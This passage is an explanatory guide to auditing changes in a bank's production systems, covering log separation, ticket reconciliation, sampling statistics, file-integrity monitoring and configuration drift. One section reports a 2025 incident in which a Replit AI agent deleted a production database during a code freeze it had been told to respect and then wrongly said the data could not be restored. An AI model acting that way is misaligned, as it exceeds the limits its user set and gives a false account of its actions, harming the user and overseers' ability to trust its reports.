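The same conflict of interest explains why GAO's control SD.01.01.02 keeps system administrators away from the logs. An administrator who controls the log can pause it before she acts or delete entries afterwards. She can also shorten the retention period so that the system automatically deletes the evidence sooner. This is less conspicuous than deleting entries herself, because it can pass for an effort to save storage.

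Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer who also administered his employer's account with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*. Pierson (2021) identifies the employer as Ubiquiti, a wireless technology company. In December 2020, Sharp used his access to the account to download gigabytes of confidential data. He changed log retention policies to conceal his activity and renamed session files to make coworkers seem responsible, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. He then posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 Bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million. Meanwhile, Ubiquiti had put him on the team responding to the breach, according to The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting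 company*.

Sharp hid his internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), but an outage at his home briefly exposed it during the theft. Investigators also traced the VPN subscription to his PayPal account. In the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, an FBI official credits "a simple technical glitch" with ending the scheme.

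Sharp could both administer the cloud systems and change how long their logs were kept, which is the combination GAO warns against, though the Justice Department doesn't name a missing control here either. Giving someone else control of the logs would have made the concealment harder, and investigators might have depended less on a faulty internet connection. It wouldn't have stopped the download, because his credentials were genuine.

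To separate the two roles, a bank can have each server send every log entry immediately to a store run by another team. The server's administrators can add entries there but can't alter or delete them. They can still stop the server from sending entries, so the other team needs an alert for when a normally busy server stops. That team shouldn't have accounts on the production servers, because its members could then change production and delete the record of it. A small bank without a second team could give an outside contractor sole control of log deletion and retention. Cryptographic methods can also make later edits to a log detectable.

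### AI agents with production credentials

An AI agent that runs commands needs credentials. If it uses a developer's, the log records its actions under her name, and, as with any shared account, nobody can tell afterwards whether she or the agent deleted a table. Giving the agent its own account solves this but doesn't show who set the task, so the bank should also keep the agent's instructions and the name of the person who gave them. AC-6 already applies to agents, because it limits the access of both users and processes acting for them.

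In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and hosts software. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced automatic separation of development databases from production ones. The public account comes largely from the two men's posts.

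By that account, the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, whose credentials still allowed it to delete the database. If Replit had enforced the freeze by revoking the agent's write access, the deletion would have failed however the agent interpreted its instructions. The agent's wrong answer about recovery also shows why an agent's description of its own actions is no substitute for a log it can't edit.

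The Akhter indictment gives a more detailed timeline, but it concerns people who allegedly asked an AI tool for help, not an agent with credentials. The two men allegedly used the tool when they didn't know the database commands they needed. At about 4:59 p.m., three minutes after the first deletion began, Muneeb allegedly asked it how to clear the system logs of database servers after deleting databases. An employee's ignorance of a system used to give it some accidental protection, but with such tools available, security depends more on what each account can do.

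The controls on human administrators need some adjustment for agents. Limiting access to an hour restricts what a person can do by hand, but an agent can issue thousands of commands in that time, so the commands its credentials allow matter more. An agent can also send more approval requests than a person can read. The bank could let the agent read production data relevant to its task, require a person's approval for a short list of actions such as deletions and permission changes, and keep backups under an account the agent can't use.

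## How do auditors establish that every change went through the approved process?

Vaults, time limits and separate logs make it harder to change the bank's production systems without approval, but they don't show that nobody did. An auditor can't rule out unapproved changes by checking change tickets alone, because a change made without a ticket isn't among them. Checking 25 tickets from the quarter for a request, an approval and a test result would miss such a change, and so would checking every ticket in the system.

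Auditors call the full list of changes in a period the population of changes. They can easily make the mistake of taking this list from the ticketing system, which omits changes made by people who skipped the process and never opened a ticket. The sample audit program in The IIA's guide tells auditors to "select a sample of changes" without naming a source, although the guide elsewhere recommends reconciling production changes with authorized ones. *Auditing IT Risk Associated With Change Management and Application Development* (2011), from the IT auditors' association ISACA, suggests sampling development projects, which would also miss changes that belong to no project. The article also lists the percentage of changes that follow the formal process as a measure, but a bank that counts only its tickets will score close to 100% even if many changes bypass the process.

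Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, warns that testing only tickets may not be enough. Tickets can also include some that never led to a change in production. The article advises auditors to determine which source gives a complete and accurate list of production changes.

### Getting the list from production

That source has to be the production systems themselves or the tools that alter them. A bank usually needs several, because each covers only some kinds of change.

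| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tool's log | Every release made with the tool | Anything installed another way |
| Dates in the production program library | Programs that someone has replaced, by whatever route | Earlier replacements of the same program, and files whose dates someone has reset |
| Database change history | Edits to tables, including those typed by hand | Edits made while the history was switched off |
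| Cloud provider's activity log | New servers, firewall rules and permissions | Changes made inside a server |

Auditors can miss changes if they rely on the dates in the program library. If someone replaced the savings program in April and again in June, the library shows only the June date. If someone installed a fraudulent version on Monday and restored the original file on Friday with its old date, the library shows no trace of either change. The deployment log shows the sequence of events better, but only for people who used the deployment tool.

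### Testing whether the list is complete

When an engineer sends an auditor a spreadsheet of every deployment from April to June, the auditor has to check that nothing is missing. According to Keiter's *SOC 2 Challenges*, an accounting firm's guide to audits of service companies, auditors prefer lists generated by a computer system to ones maintained by hand, but they still need evidence that the list is complete. In Richards's *Listing of all software and infrastructure production changes*, a help page from the compliance company Thoropass, the company asks clients for the type and deployment date of each production change, plus screenshots, the query or source documents to show that the list is complete.

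The query is the best place to start, because a small choice in it can remove exactly the changes the auditor is looking for. The auditor should run it, or watch someone run it, and read each condition:

- *Systems.* The bank may have a second deployment tool for its mobile app, or a few old servers that no tool covers. GAO has auditors reconcile an agency's inventory of system components with other listings of them. The resulting inventory tells the auditor which systems the deployment logs ought to cover.
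- *Filters.* A query for successful deployments leaves out one that failed after updating three of eight servers, even though those three servers changed. A query that excludes automatic accounts leaves out anything an engineer did while logged in as one.
- *Period.* Many logs use Coordinated Universal Time. A deployment in New York at 8:30 p.m. on June 30 carries a July 1 date in such a log, so it can fall out of both quarters if the auditor isn't consistent. If the tool deletes entries after 60 days, a query in July returns nothing from April.
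- *Size.* Some tools stop exporting after a fixed number of rows. The auditor can compare the number of rows in the spreadsheet with the total on the tool's own screen.

If the deployment tool numbers production deployments consecutively, auditors can check its list for removed entries. A list that runs from 8,101 to 8,512 should have 412 entries, and a gap would suggest that somebody had removed one. The numbers wouldn't help auditors find a deployment that the tool never recorded.

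To look for changes missing from the list, the auditor collects examples of changes from other sources, such as incident reports, suppliers' release notices, announcements to customers and file dates on the servers, and checks that each one is on the list. If the bank told customers about a new savings screen on May 6, the list should contain a deployment on or shortly before that date.

To test whether the list is complete, an auditor has to choose changes on the server and look for them in the list. Tracing an entry from the list to the server shows only that the entry is real. Even when starting from the server, the auditor tends to pick changes that somebody noticed, because these are more likely to turn up in an announcement or an incident report.

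### Matching 412 deployments to 398 tickets

The auditor can now reconcile the deployments with the tickets, which means matching two independently produced lists and explaining every item that appears in only one. The bank has 412 deployments and 398 tickets for the quarter. A program pairs them by ticket number and finds 391 matches, leaving 21 deployments without a ticket and 7 tickets without a deployment.

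The IIA suggests comparing the number of changes made in production with the number authorized, and investigating any difference, because a single unauthorized change can do severe damage. Comparing only the totals would understate the problem here. They differ by 14, but 21 deployments have no matching ticket and 7 tickets have no matching deployment. If another 14 tickets had led to no deployment, the totals would be equal, but the 21 deployments would still be unmatched.

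The auditor takes the 21 deployments one at a time:

| Deployments | Explanation | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Retries of a failed deployment, or rollbacks to the previous version | That the installed version is the one already approved |
| 5 | Emergency repairs, which the bank approves afterwards in a separate register | That each was a real emergency, and that the approval met the bank's deadline |
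| 3 | Automatic redeployments, after the tool replaced a faulty server | That the new server received the current approved version |
| 1 | None | Everything described below |

The auditor still has to verify an explanation. An engineer can label a deployment "retry" but install something new, so the auditor compares the version numbers or hashes.

The emergency repairs deserve similar suspicion, since anyone can avoid normal approval by calling a change urgent. *A Checklist for Process Improvement* (Kim, 2007) reports that well-run IT organizations tend to classify fewer than 5% of their changes as emergencies, and that auditors often treat a rate above 10% as a sign that people are bypassing the process. The bank's five emergency repairs are about 1.2% of its 412 deployments, so it has no obvious problem of this kind. The auditor would still examine all five, because a random sample of 25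 deployments would have a 73% chance of containing none of them.

### Following up the one without an explanation

The log shows that an engineer's account was used to install a new version of the savings program at 9:52 p.m. on May 14. The auditor compares it with the previous version and finds one altered line, which nobody had reviewed. The line waives the early-withdrawal fee on one type of account.

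The engineer says that a manager in the savings department approved the change in a chat message. Sathyanarayanan notes that some organizations delete such messages after 60 to 90 days, and by September the bank has deleted this one. The manager remembers the conversation, but memory is weak evidence of exactly what they agreed to. The bank's process required a ticket and a review in any case, so the auditor records the change as unauthorized.

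The next task is to find out how far the problem extends. Someone independent of the engineer lists every withdrawal with a waived fee and checks whether the engineer, or anyone close to the engineer, benefited. The auditor reviews other deployments from the same account, including those in earlier quarters, and asks why the tool accepted a deployment without a ticket number. If the field was optional, every engineer could have done the same, and the bank has a faulty control as well as one bad change. Opening a ticket now is reasonable, but it must show its true date. A ticket backdated to May would make the change appear approved in next year's reconciliation and destroy the evidence that this year's produced.

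### Tickets without deployments, and matches that prove little

The seven leftover tickets are less alarming, but some of them matter. Suppose the bank canceled or postponed three of the changes, and two more went out in a release that the program had already paired with another ticket. Someone marked the sixth complete although nobody had installed the change, so the savings department wrongly believes it has the fix. Knight Capital similarly failed to install a change on one of its servers.

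The last ticket is for a correction to customer balances, which a database administrator typed directly into a table. The change was approved but never went through the deployment tool. The bank therefore has a route into production that the 412 rows don't cover, so the auditor needs to reconcile the database's change history separately.

The 391 matches also need some testing, because the program paired them by ticket number and an engineer can type the number of any open ticket. For each pair, a computer can check that the approval came before the deployment, that the author and approver were different people, and that the installed version was the approved one. It can also flag a ticket number that appears on unusually many deployments.

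The two lists must also be independent. *The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, describes release tools that create and update change tickets automatically. This saves work and can produce a more accurate record than manual entry. But if the tool opens a ticket whenever it deploys something, every deployment will have a ticket, whether or not anyone approved it. A perfect match would then show only that the tool was working. The auditor has to match deployments to a record that the deployment can't create, such as a colleague's approval of the code.

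### A change that appears in neither list

Suppose an administrator logs in to the savings server and changes one number in the interest rate file without opening a ticket or using a deployment tool. The reconciliation still shows 412 deployments, 398 tickets and one unexplained item, because the edit is in neither list.

UNLV's *Case Study*, a teaching case about a fictional insurer, describes a process that could easily miss an unauthorized change. The insurer's production control team works only during business hours. After hours, a programmer who needs to change a program creates a ticket, takes a one-time password from a file cabinet, notes the ticket number in a log, and moves the program into production alone. Each morning an administrator checks only that the paperwork is complete. A programmer with a genuine ticket for one repair could therefore use the same password to make a second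 change without leaving a gap in the paperwork.

The insurer also records every processing disruption but doesn't compare those records with its change records. If a fault begins at 2 a.m. and no change was recorded around that time, that is a good reason to look for an unrecorded change. The comparison wouldn't find a fraud that caused no disruption.

To find direct edits, the bank needs evidence that doesn't depend on the release process. It can match each administrator's login on a production server to a ticket that explains it, and review the database's change history for edits from personal accounts. It can also compare the hashes of the files on the server with those of the approved files, which would expose the altered rate file even if the login was never recorded. These records are more convincing if the administrators can't edit them.

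### How much can a sample show?

Reconciliation checks every deployment for an approval, but a person has to judge whether the tests were adequate and whether the review was too quick, such as one minute for a 900-line change. Auditors rarely have time to do that for every change, so they take a sample.

Suppose 5% of the changes in a long list are improper. The chance that one randomly chosen change is proper is 0.95. The chance that two are both proper is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. In general, if a share *p* of the changes is improper, the chance that *n* random choices miss them all is

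(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of changes are improper, an auditor who samples 25 at random has about a 28% chance of finding none of them.

To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor needs 59 changes, since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%. If all 59 are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To say with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean changes. Dividing 3 by the number of clean changes approximates this upper limit, and 3/299 is about 1%. By the exact formula, 25 clean changes let the auditor say only that the rate is below about 11%.

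The 95% means that if the true rate were 5%, more than 95% of samples of 59 would contain at least one exception. This is different from a 95% chance that this bank's rate is below 5%, which would also depend on what else the auditor knew about the bank.

These rates are less reassuring when they become numbers of changes. A bank that makes 2,000 changes a year could have 19 improper ones and still have a rate below 1%. One may be enough to steal from customers, and a sample is very unlikely to contain it:

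| Random sample | Chance of finding an improper change if 5% are improper | If 1% are improper | If exactly one in 2,000 is improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 22% | 1.25% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 2.95% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | 95% | 14.95% |

The last column is simply the sample size divided by 2,000. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad change, the auditor would have to examine 1,900 of the 2,000. (The other columns treat the list as very long, so in a list of 2,000 the chances are slightly better.)

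Matching the whole population avoids this problem for anything a computer can check. A program can compare 2,000 deployments with their tickets in moments. If one has no ticket, the program will find it, provided the deployment is in the log and nobody attached another change's ticket number to it. In the bank's quarter, a random sample of 25 deployments would have included the unexplained one only about 6% of the time. It makes sense to match everything first and use the auditor's limited hours for questions that need judgment.

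The formula also assumes that every change has the same chance of selection, so it doesn't apply if the bank's staff choose the sample or if the auditor takes the first 59 rows. An auditor who suspects concealment would do better to examine deployments made late at night, or just after someone edited a review rule, than to add ten more random ones. But finding no problems in those deployments is only weak evidence about the rate among the other changes.

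None of this mathematics helps with a change that is missing from the list. Its chance of selection is zero, however large the sample.

### What "no exceptions found" means

Auditors call a failed test item an exception. "No exceptions found" means that every item they tested passed, and how much comfort this offers depends on what they tested:

- In 25 tickets, it means that people who opened tickets generally completed them. It says nothing about people who didn't.
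- In 59 random deployments from a complete log, it supports a rate of improper deployments below 5%.
- In a match of all 412 deployments, it means that each has a corresponding approval record. Direct edits remain untested, and some of the approvals may have been careless.

None of these results shows that the bank had no unauthorized changes.

According to GAO, an auditor may assess a control's design, whether the organization has put it into operation, and whether it operates effectively. A clean sample is mostly evidence about the last. If the bank's rules let engineers approve their own changes, 59 correctly completed tickets would show that everyone followed the rules, but the control would still be badly designed. GAO also has auditors consider whether people applied the control at the relevant times and consistently through the period. A sample drawn entirely from April can't show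 that the bank kept reviewing changes in June, when two reviewers were on leave.

A test can also find no exceptions because it isn't working. For example, a bug in the matching program might pair every deployment with a ticket, even deployments that have none. Auditors can easily check for this by adding a made-up deployment without a ticket to a copy of the data and confirming that the program reports it. Similarly, a monitoring tool that watches the wrong folders will produce no alerts, so GAO has auditors inspect the tool's settings and a selection of managers' reviews of its results.

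Auditors and managers sometimes dismiss a single exception as isolated too quickly. If one change in a random sample of 25 is improper, the observed rate is 4%, but by the same reasoning as before, the true rate could be as high as about 18%. Calling the exception isolated requires a reason. For example, the auditor may have traced its cause and confirmed that the cause affected nothing else.

### Does looking for unauthorized changes make a difference?

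In a 2006 study for the IT Process Institute, a small research firm in Oregon, Gene Kim, Kurt Milne and Dan Phelps tried to find out which IT controls matter most. They surveyed IT organizations about the controls they used, and looked for correlations with 25 measures of operations, security and audit performance. The magazine Baseline puts the number of organizations at 98, while the IT Process Institute's *Reframing IT Audit and Control Resource Decisions* gives 96. According to Baseline, 21 controls had the greatest effect.

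In SC Media's *Go from ‘visibly victimized’ to ‘silently competent’*, Kim reported that every high-performing organization actively monitored its systems for unauthorized changes and had defined consequences for people who made them intentionally. No medium or low performer had either control. The two seemed to matter far more than the 63 other controls in the comparison.

High performers also detected security breaches faster, typically in minutes, compared with hours for medium performers and days for low performers. A breach at a high performer was 84% less likely to cause a loss than one at a low performer, and 29% less likely than one at a medium performer.

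These differences are large, but monitoring may not have caused them. A well-run organization with plenty of money may have better monitoring and also, for other reasons, fewer losses, and Kim reported that the high performers received three times as much budget. The breach figures are also biased, because an organization that monitors its systems discovers harmless breaches as well as harmful ones, while Kim noted that low performers learned of theirs from customers and newspapers. Low performers therefore know mostly about the damaging breaches, which makes their share of harmful breaches look higher than it is.

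Kim also had a commercial interest in the result. He co-founded the institute and was chief technology officer of Tripwire, which sells software for detecting changes. The findings could still be correct, and Kim says that three universities took part in the research. But a perfect division between high performers and everyone else, in fewer than a hundred organizations, needs independent replication.

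The IT Process Institute (2007) carried out a larger study itself, with Tripwire among the sponsors. It surveyed 341 organizations about 57 practices, grouped into twelve sets, and reported that seven sets predicted top performance while five had no statistically significant effect. Tracking and overseeing changes was necessary but not sufficient. Monitoring for exceptions to the process and responding to them predicted top performance better than many recognized best practices did. Organizations that limited access to production and detected changes to its configuration also performed better.

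The second study gives some support to the first, though it has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. It suggests that a bank gains little from collecting tickets if nobody investigates deployments that lack one. Forrester later found, as DORA did, that advisory boards don't seem to reduce failed changes. This doesn't contradict the second study, because monitoring can find changes that nobody brought to a board.

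## How does file-integrity monitoring work, and what does it miss?

File-integrity monitoring software computes the hashes and other attributes of chosen files, compares them with a baseline (the recorded approved state), and reports every file that someone has added, deleted or altered. It can therefore detect an administrator's manual edit to an interest rate file, which leaves no ticket or deployment record but changes the file's hash.

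### The break-ins behind Tripwire

The best-known early program of this kind, Tripwire, came from Purdue University. In the fall of 1991, Gene Kim, an undergraduate who later led the 2006 study of IT controls, asked his professor, Eugene Spafford, for a research project. Hours earlier, Spafford had been wondering how to tell, after a break-in, which files the intruder had altered, according to Kim and Spafford's *Writing, Supporting, and Evaluating Tripwire* (1994). They released the program for free in November 1992.

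Administrators at the time kept checklists of each system file's size, date and owner, sometimes with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents. An intruder who gained root could defeat these checklists by resetting the date, or by writing directly to the disk so that the date never changed. Checksums offered little more protection. Kim and Spafford's *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire* mentions programs, available on online bulletin boards, that made an altered file match its old checksum.

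### From a list of files to a report

Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe a procedure that integrity monitors still broadly follow:

1. The administrator lists the files and folders to watch, and the attributes that matter for each. For a program, that means everything except the time someone last read it. For a log that grows all day, Tripwire can ignore new contents and increases in size but still report a log that shrinks, which may mean that somebody deleted entries.
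2. On a freshly installed machine with no network connection, Tripwire records the attributes and hashes of every listed file. This record is the baseline.
3. The administrator moves the baseline, the list and Tripwire itself to storage that nobody can write to from the running system.
4. Tripwire scans the files again on a schedule, preferably daily, and compares the results with the baseline.
5. It reports each file that has appeared, disappeared or changed, with the expected and observed values.
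6. The administrator reviews the report and updates the baseline for the legitimate changes.

Tripwire came with seven checksum and hash functions and applied two of them by default, so an intruder who changed a file would have to keep both values the same to avoid detection. It also avoided using the system's own utilities, because an intruder might have replaced them.

Tripwire's setting for growing logs doesn't detect an intruder who overwrites an entry with one of the same length, because the log doesn't shrink.

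### An altered login program

Suppose an intruder replaces the login program on the bank's server with one that also accepts a secret password. The intruder pads the new program to the original's size, resets its modification date, and varies the padding until its checksum matches the original's.

| Attribute | Baseline | Server today |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 48,128 bytes | 48,128 bytes |
| Last modified | March 3, 9:14 a.m. | March 3, 9:14 a.m. |
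| 16-bit checksum | 7A3F | 7A3F |
| SHA-256 hash | begins 9c41e07b | begins 52d8a6f0 |

Only the hash reveals the replacement. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a computer can quickly find padding that gives the replacement the same checksum as the original. For a real login program of 47 kilobytes, Kim and Spafford report that an ordinary workstation found a match of the same length in 0.42 seconds. Their magazine article gives about ten minutes for a similar file on the same model of computer, which would hardly have deterred an intruder either. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, which makes the same search infeasible.

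A weak hash function can also help an insider avoid detection. One of Tripwire's two default functions was MD5, and since 2004 researchers have known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 value. A developer could prepare a harmless program and a harmful one this way, get the harmless one approved, and later swap in the harmful one without changing the MD5 value. The technique doesn't help an intruder match a file that already exists.

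### Why an alert is not yet a finding

A changed hash doesn't show whether anyone approved the change, so a reviewer has to look for an approval that covers that file on that server. If there is none, the change is unauthorized. If there is one, the reviewer compares the file's new hash with the hash of the approved version. If they differ, someone installed something other than the approved version. If they match, the reviewer only has to check who installed the file.

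To save effort, some teams dismiss every alert from a scheduled maintenance period. An administrator who edits the rate file during Saturday night's update would then escape notice.

Many early alerts had ordinary explanations. *Experiences with Tripwire* (1994) describes administrators who found hundreds of altered programs, then learned that a colleague had changed them without following the local notification policy. Dozens of sites reported using Tripwire to enforce such policies on their own staff, which Kim and Spafford hadn't expected when they wrote it.

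### How approved hashes reduce the alerts

Suppose a monthly operating-system update replaces 1,500 files on each of the bank's 40 servers. The monitor produces 60,000 alerts, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need 83 hours to look at them all. Kim and Spafford thought that even 300 lines a day from each machine would defeat the purpose. In practice, alert fatigue eventually leads somebody to click "accept all", and any unauthorized change among the 60,000 becomes part of the new baseline. The monitor can then be worse than useless, because its next scan will treat the tampered file as correct.

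Excluding busy folders reduces the number of alerts but gives an intruder somewhere to hide files. A list of approved hashes works better. The software's supplier, or the bank's own build system, publishes the hash of every file in a release. When a file changes, the monitor looks up the new hash and closes the alert if the hash belongs to the approved release. If 59,988 of 60,000 alerts match, a person has only 12 to investigate. Kim and Spafford proposed in 1993 that operating-system suppliers publish such lists.

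The list of approved versions has to specify which version belongs on each server now. If it accepts every version the bank ever approved, someone could reinstall an old program with a known security hole without triggering an alert. Comparing servers with the current release also finds updates that never arrived. On the server that Knight Capital's technician missed, the old files hadn't changed, so a monitor that looked only for changes would not have raised an alert. A comparison with the new release would have shown that the new code was missing. Settings files need more work because many legitimately differ between machines.

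### A baseline taken too late

File-integrity monitoring misses changes made before the baseline was taken. If an intruder replaces the login program on Monday and the bank takes its baseline on Tuesday, every later scan will compare the program with its altered version and find no change. Kim and Spafford knew of a site whose administrators had built their baseline from a machine they believed was clean, but it was the first machine the intruders had attacked.

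This problem also makes it hard to tell from Tripwire's early record how often it missed intruders. By early 1994 thousands of machines were running it, but its developers had heard of only seven cases in which it exposed an intruder. During a wave of internet break-ins that year, Spafford asked publicly whether any site with Tripwire had suffered one, and nobody reported any. The developers thought the most likely explanation was that people who installed Tripwire were unusually careful about security, but they recognized that some sites might have installed it after a break-in they still didn't know about.

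An organization can largely avoid the problem by taking the baseline from the supplier's or build system's hashes instead of a running server, as long as the release itself is sound. Later updates to the baseline need the same care. Kim and Spafford resisted adding a convenient update feature for almost a year because an intruder could use it to rewrite the baseline, but they eventually added it because supposedly static files kept changing. An organization can treat each baseline update as a separate change and have it approved by someone who didn't make the edits.

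### Changes that come and go between scans

If someone alters a file and restores it two days later, a weekly scan has a 2 in 7 chance of catching the change, assuming the timing is unrelated to the scan schedule. If the change lasts only 45 minutes, as long as Knight's losses took, the chance is about 1 in 224 with weekly scans and 1 in 32 with daily ones. An insider who knows the schedule can avoid detection entirely by altering and restoring the file between scans.

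Continuous monitoring catches most edits that someone reverses before the next scheduled scan, because the operating system notifies the monitor whenever a program writes to a watched file. Scheduled scans are still worth running, because an administrator could stop the monitor, or start the server from another disk, and edit the files while the monitor is off.

Even an immediate alert comes after the change. Motara (2005), in *File Integrity Checking*, calls the time between an alteration and the check an "opportunity gap", and built a tool to remove it for programs on Linux. The tool works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before a program runs, the tool compares its hash with a baseline and can block an altered or unknown file. Motara judged the added computation negligible, but a legitimate new program won't run either until someone adds it to the baseline.

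### What never appears in a watched file

An intruder who takes over a running program can alter its instructions in memory and leave the file on disk untouched. Motara's tool doesn't prevent this, though it makes it harder for the intruder to install a program that survives a restart. Regular restarts clear the altered memory, but the intruder may be able to return the same way.

Kernel-level measurement gives better evidence of what a machine has run. The kernel hashes each program when loading it and adds the hash to a list. A security chip keeps a running summary of the list. Even root can't rewrite that summary while the machine is on, so deleting an entry from the list creates a mismatch between the two. This catches an altered program that somebody ran and then removed, but not a program altered in memory after it loaded.

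File monitoring is also of little use for detecting tampering in databases. Every deposit changes the files that hold customers' balances, so the files' hashes differ at every scan whether or not anyone has tampered with them. The bank needs the database's own change history to find an administrator who typed in a new balance.

### When the administrator controls the monitor

The people best able to edit a server's files often also run its monitor. An administrator with root access can hide an edit by taking the file off the watch list, pausing the monitor, or accepting the edit into the baseline. A skilled intruder can alter the kernel so that the monitor reads the original login program while the server runs an altered one.

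Read-only storage protects the baseline, but it doesn't help if the kernel gives the monitor false information. As with the administrators' logs, the bank can put a separate team in charge of the baseline, the watch list and the results. That team can periodically copy a server's disk and compute the hashes on a clean machine, where the suspect kernel isn't running.

### Containers that last ten minutes

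A cloud system may start extra containers when customer demand is high and delete them minutes later, so a nightly scan would miss most of them. The bank can instead compare the hash of each container image with that of the approved release before the container starts. It can check a file of model weights the same way.

The bank can then make the container's files read-only while it runs. Engineers build and release a new image instead of repairing a live container, so any attempt to write to the program files is suspicious. Someone could still alter the container's memory or any writable storage attached to it. Someone with permission to start containers might also start one from a different image, so the bank should log the image hash for every container and keep those records after the container is gone.

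### What the standards require

Organizations that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1*, published in June 2024. The Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) still describe that version as current. Requirement 11.5.2 calls for a mechanism that compares critical files at least once a week and alerts staff to unauthorized changes, additions and deletions.

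"Critical" usually means files that rarely change but whose alteration could signal a break-in, such as programs, settings and archived logs. Monitoring products generally come with a list of operating system files, such as the login program, but the organization has to add files from its own applications. A bank that keeps the default list may therefore leave its savings program unmonitored.

The standard also lets an organization design its own control, as long as the control meets a stated objective. For 11.5.2, the objective is that unauthorized personnel can't modify critical files without triggering an alert. Read literally, this doesn't cover an administrator who is permitted to edit the rate file but does so without approval. The ordinary requirement is safer because it covers unauthorized modifications by anyone.

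A separate requirement, 11.6.1, covers payment pages. A shop's payment page may load scripts from other companies, so a thief can add card-stealing code without changing anything on the shop's server. The shop therefore has to check the page as a customer's browser receives it, either weekly or at an interval the shop justifies with a risk analysis.

NIST's control SI-7 is more flexible. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-7 Software, Firmware, And Information Integrity*, it requires tools that detect unauthorized changes but lets each organization decide which software and information the tools cover and what happens after a detection. Open Security Architecture notes that the current revision of NIST's catalog added the duty to act on detected changes. NIST expects automatic notification only for high-impact systems, so on a moderate-impact system a detected change might go unnoticed until someone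 opens the report.

### What an auditor inspects

Under GAO's control CM.02.03.03, auditors review the monitoring tool's settings and what managers did about its past output. It makes sense to check coverage first, because the tool can't report on a server that doesn't have it. The auditor compares the list of monitored machines with the full inventory, checks that the watched folders include the bank's own programs, and reads every exclusion. Such gaps occur in large organizations. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) recommended that the department enforce its standards for preventing and detecting unauthorized changes "across all platforms and applications".

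The auditor checks how often the tool compares files, where the baseline came from, who can edit it, and which hash function the tool uses. GAO lists cyclical redundancy checks alongside cryptographic hashes as ways to monitor integrity, but Kim and Spafford matched a checksum of the cyclical redundancy kind in under a second. Such checks can detect damage from a failing disk, but an auditor shouldn't accept them as protection against deliberate changes. The auditor can also run a live test, in which someone makes a harmless, approved edit to a watched file, to see whether an alert reaches the right people and how long it takes.

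The auditor then selects past alerts and traces how each was resolved. If the bank closed an alert as a routine update, the file's hash should match the approved release. If no approved change explains the alert, the records should show an investigation, a decision to restore or keep the file, and the date of each. The auditor should also check when alerts were closed, because if one person closed 900 in the same minute, nobody read them.

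## How is configuration drift detected, and when does it reveal an unauthorized change?

A monitor that hashes files on the bank's own servers can't check a cloud firewall rule, because the cloud provider stores the rule. The bank has to retrieve the current rule from the provider and compare it with the one it approved. Configuration drift is a difference between a system's actual settings and its approved settings.

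The comparison requires a written record of what the bank approved. Many organizations keep this record in text files that list the servers, networks, firewall rules and permissions a system should have, a practice called infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform, or CloudFormation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), reads the files and creates or alters cloud resources to match. The files describe the declared state, and the live settings are the actual state. The files are stored in a code repository, so a colleague can review a new firewall rule the way she would review code.

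### Three ways to manage a group of servers

How strongly a configuration difference suggests an unauthorized change depends on how an organization manages its servers. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) distinguishes three approaches.

Under divergent management, administrators change servers by hand, and the servers gradually drift from the baseline. Traugott and Brown suggest asking how the staff change a live server, how the same change gets into the build for new servers, and how it reaches a server that was down when the change was made. If the answers differ, the servers are probably diverging.

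Under convergent management, a tool regularly checks a chosen set of files and corrects any that differ from the baseline. The servers become more alike, but files outside the set can still vary.

Under congruent management, every server matches a complete description of its disk, apart from user data and logs. The tool keeps an ordered journal of every change and can rebuild a lost server by replaying the journal. A site passes the test for congruence if its staff could rebuild their oldest and most complex server unattended in about an hour, restoring only the users' data from backup.

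On divergent servers, a drift report may list thousands of differences left by years of manual work, and one malicious edit is hard to find among them. On congruent servers, any difference means that code, procedures or security failed. Traugott and Brown recommend treating all three as a security breach, because nobody can be sure what else changed on the disk. Staff fix the cause and then rebuild the server. Traugott and Brown had a stake in this advice, since their tool, isconf, was built for congruent management. But the reasoning also holds for containers, which engineers replace instead of repairing.

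### One cycle of drift detection

AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* works through a firewall example. A developer who is debugging an application opens a port by hand in the web console and forgets to close it. A detection cycle then has five steps:

1. *Read the approved settings.* The template, CloudFormation's file of declared settings, allows incoming web traffic on port 80 and nothing else.
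2. *Query the live system.* The firewall has two incoming rules, one for port 80 and one for port 22, which people use to log in to a server remotely. The second rule admits only the developer's address.
3. *Compare.* The rule for port 22 exists in the live system but not in the template.
4. *Classify.* Someone judges how serious the difference is, finds out who made it, and looks for an approval. A route for remote logins deserves faster attention than a changed label.
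5. *Correct or approve.* In the example, the team has CloudFormation remove the rule. If the server had needed remote logins, the team could have added the rule to the template through the usual review.

CloudFormation's standard preview would have missed the open port because it compares the new template with the last one deployed, and here the two are identical. In November 2025, AWS introduced a preview that also includes the actual state of the resources (AWS, 2025).

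A second example in the walkthrough shows why all three versions matter. A template gives a small program 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 MB in the console. A colleague who doesn't know about the repair later changes the template to 256 MB. Her change would halve the program's memory and perhaps bring back the outage, although comparing only the templates would suggest that she is doubling it. The team should put 512 MB in the template instead. The first example also involved a manual edit outside the approved files, but the team should reverse that edit.

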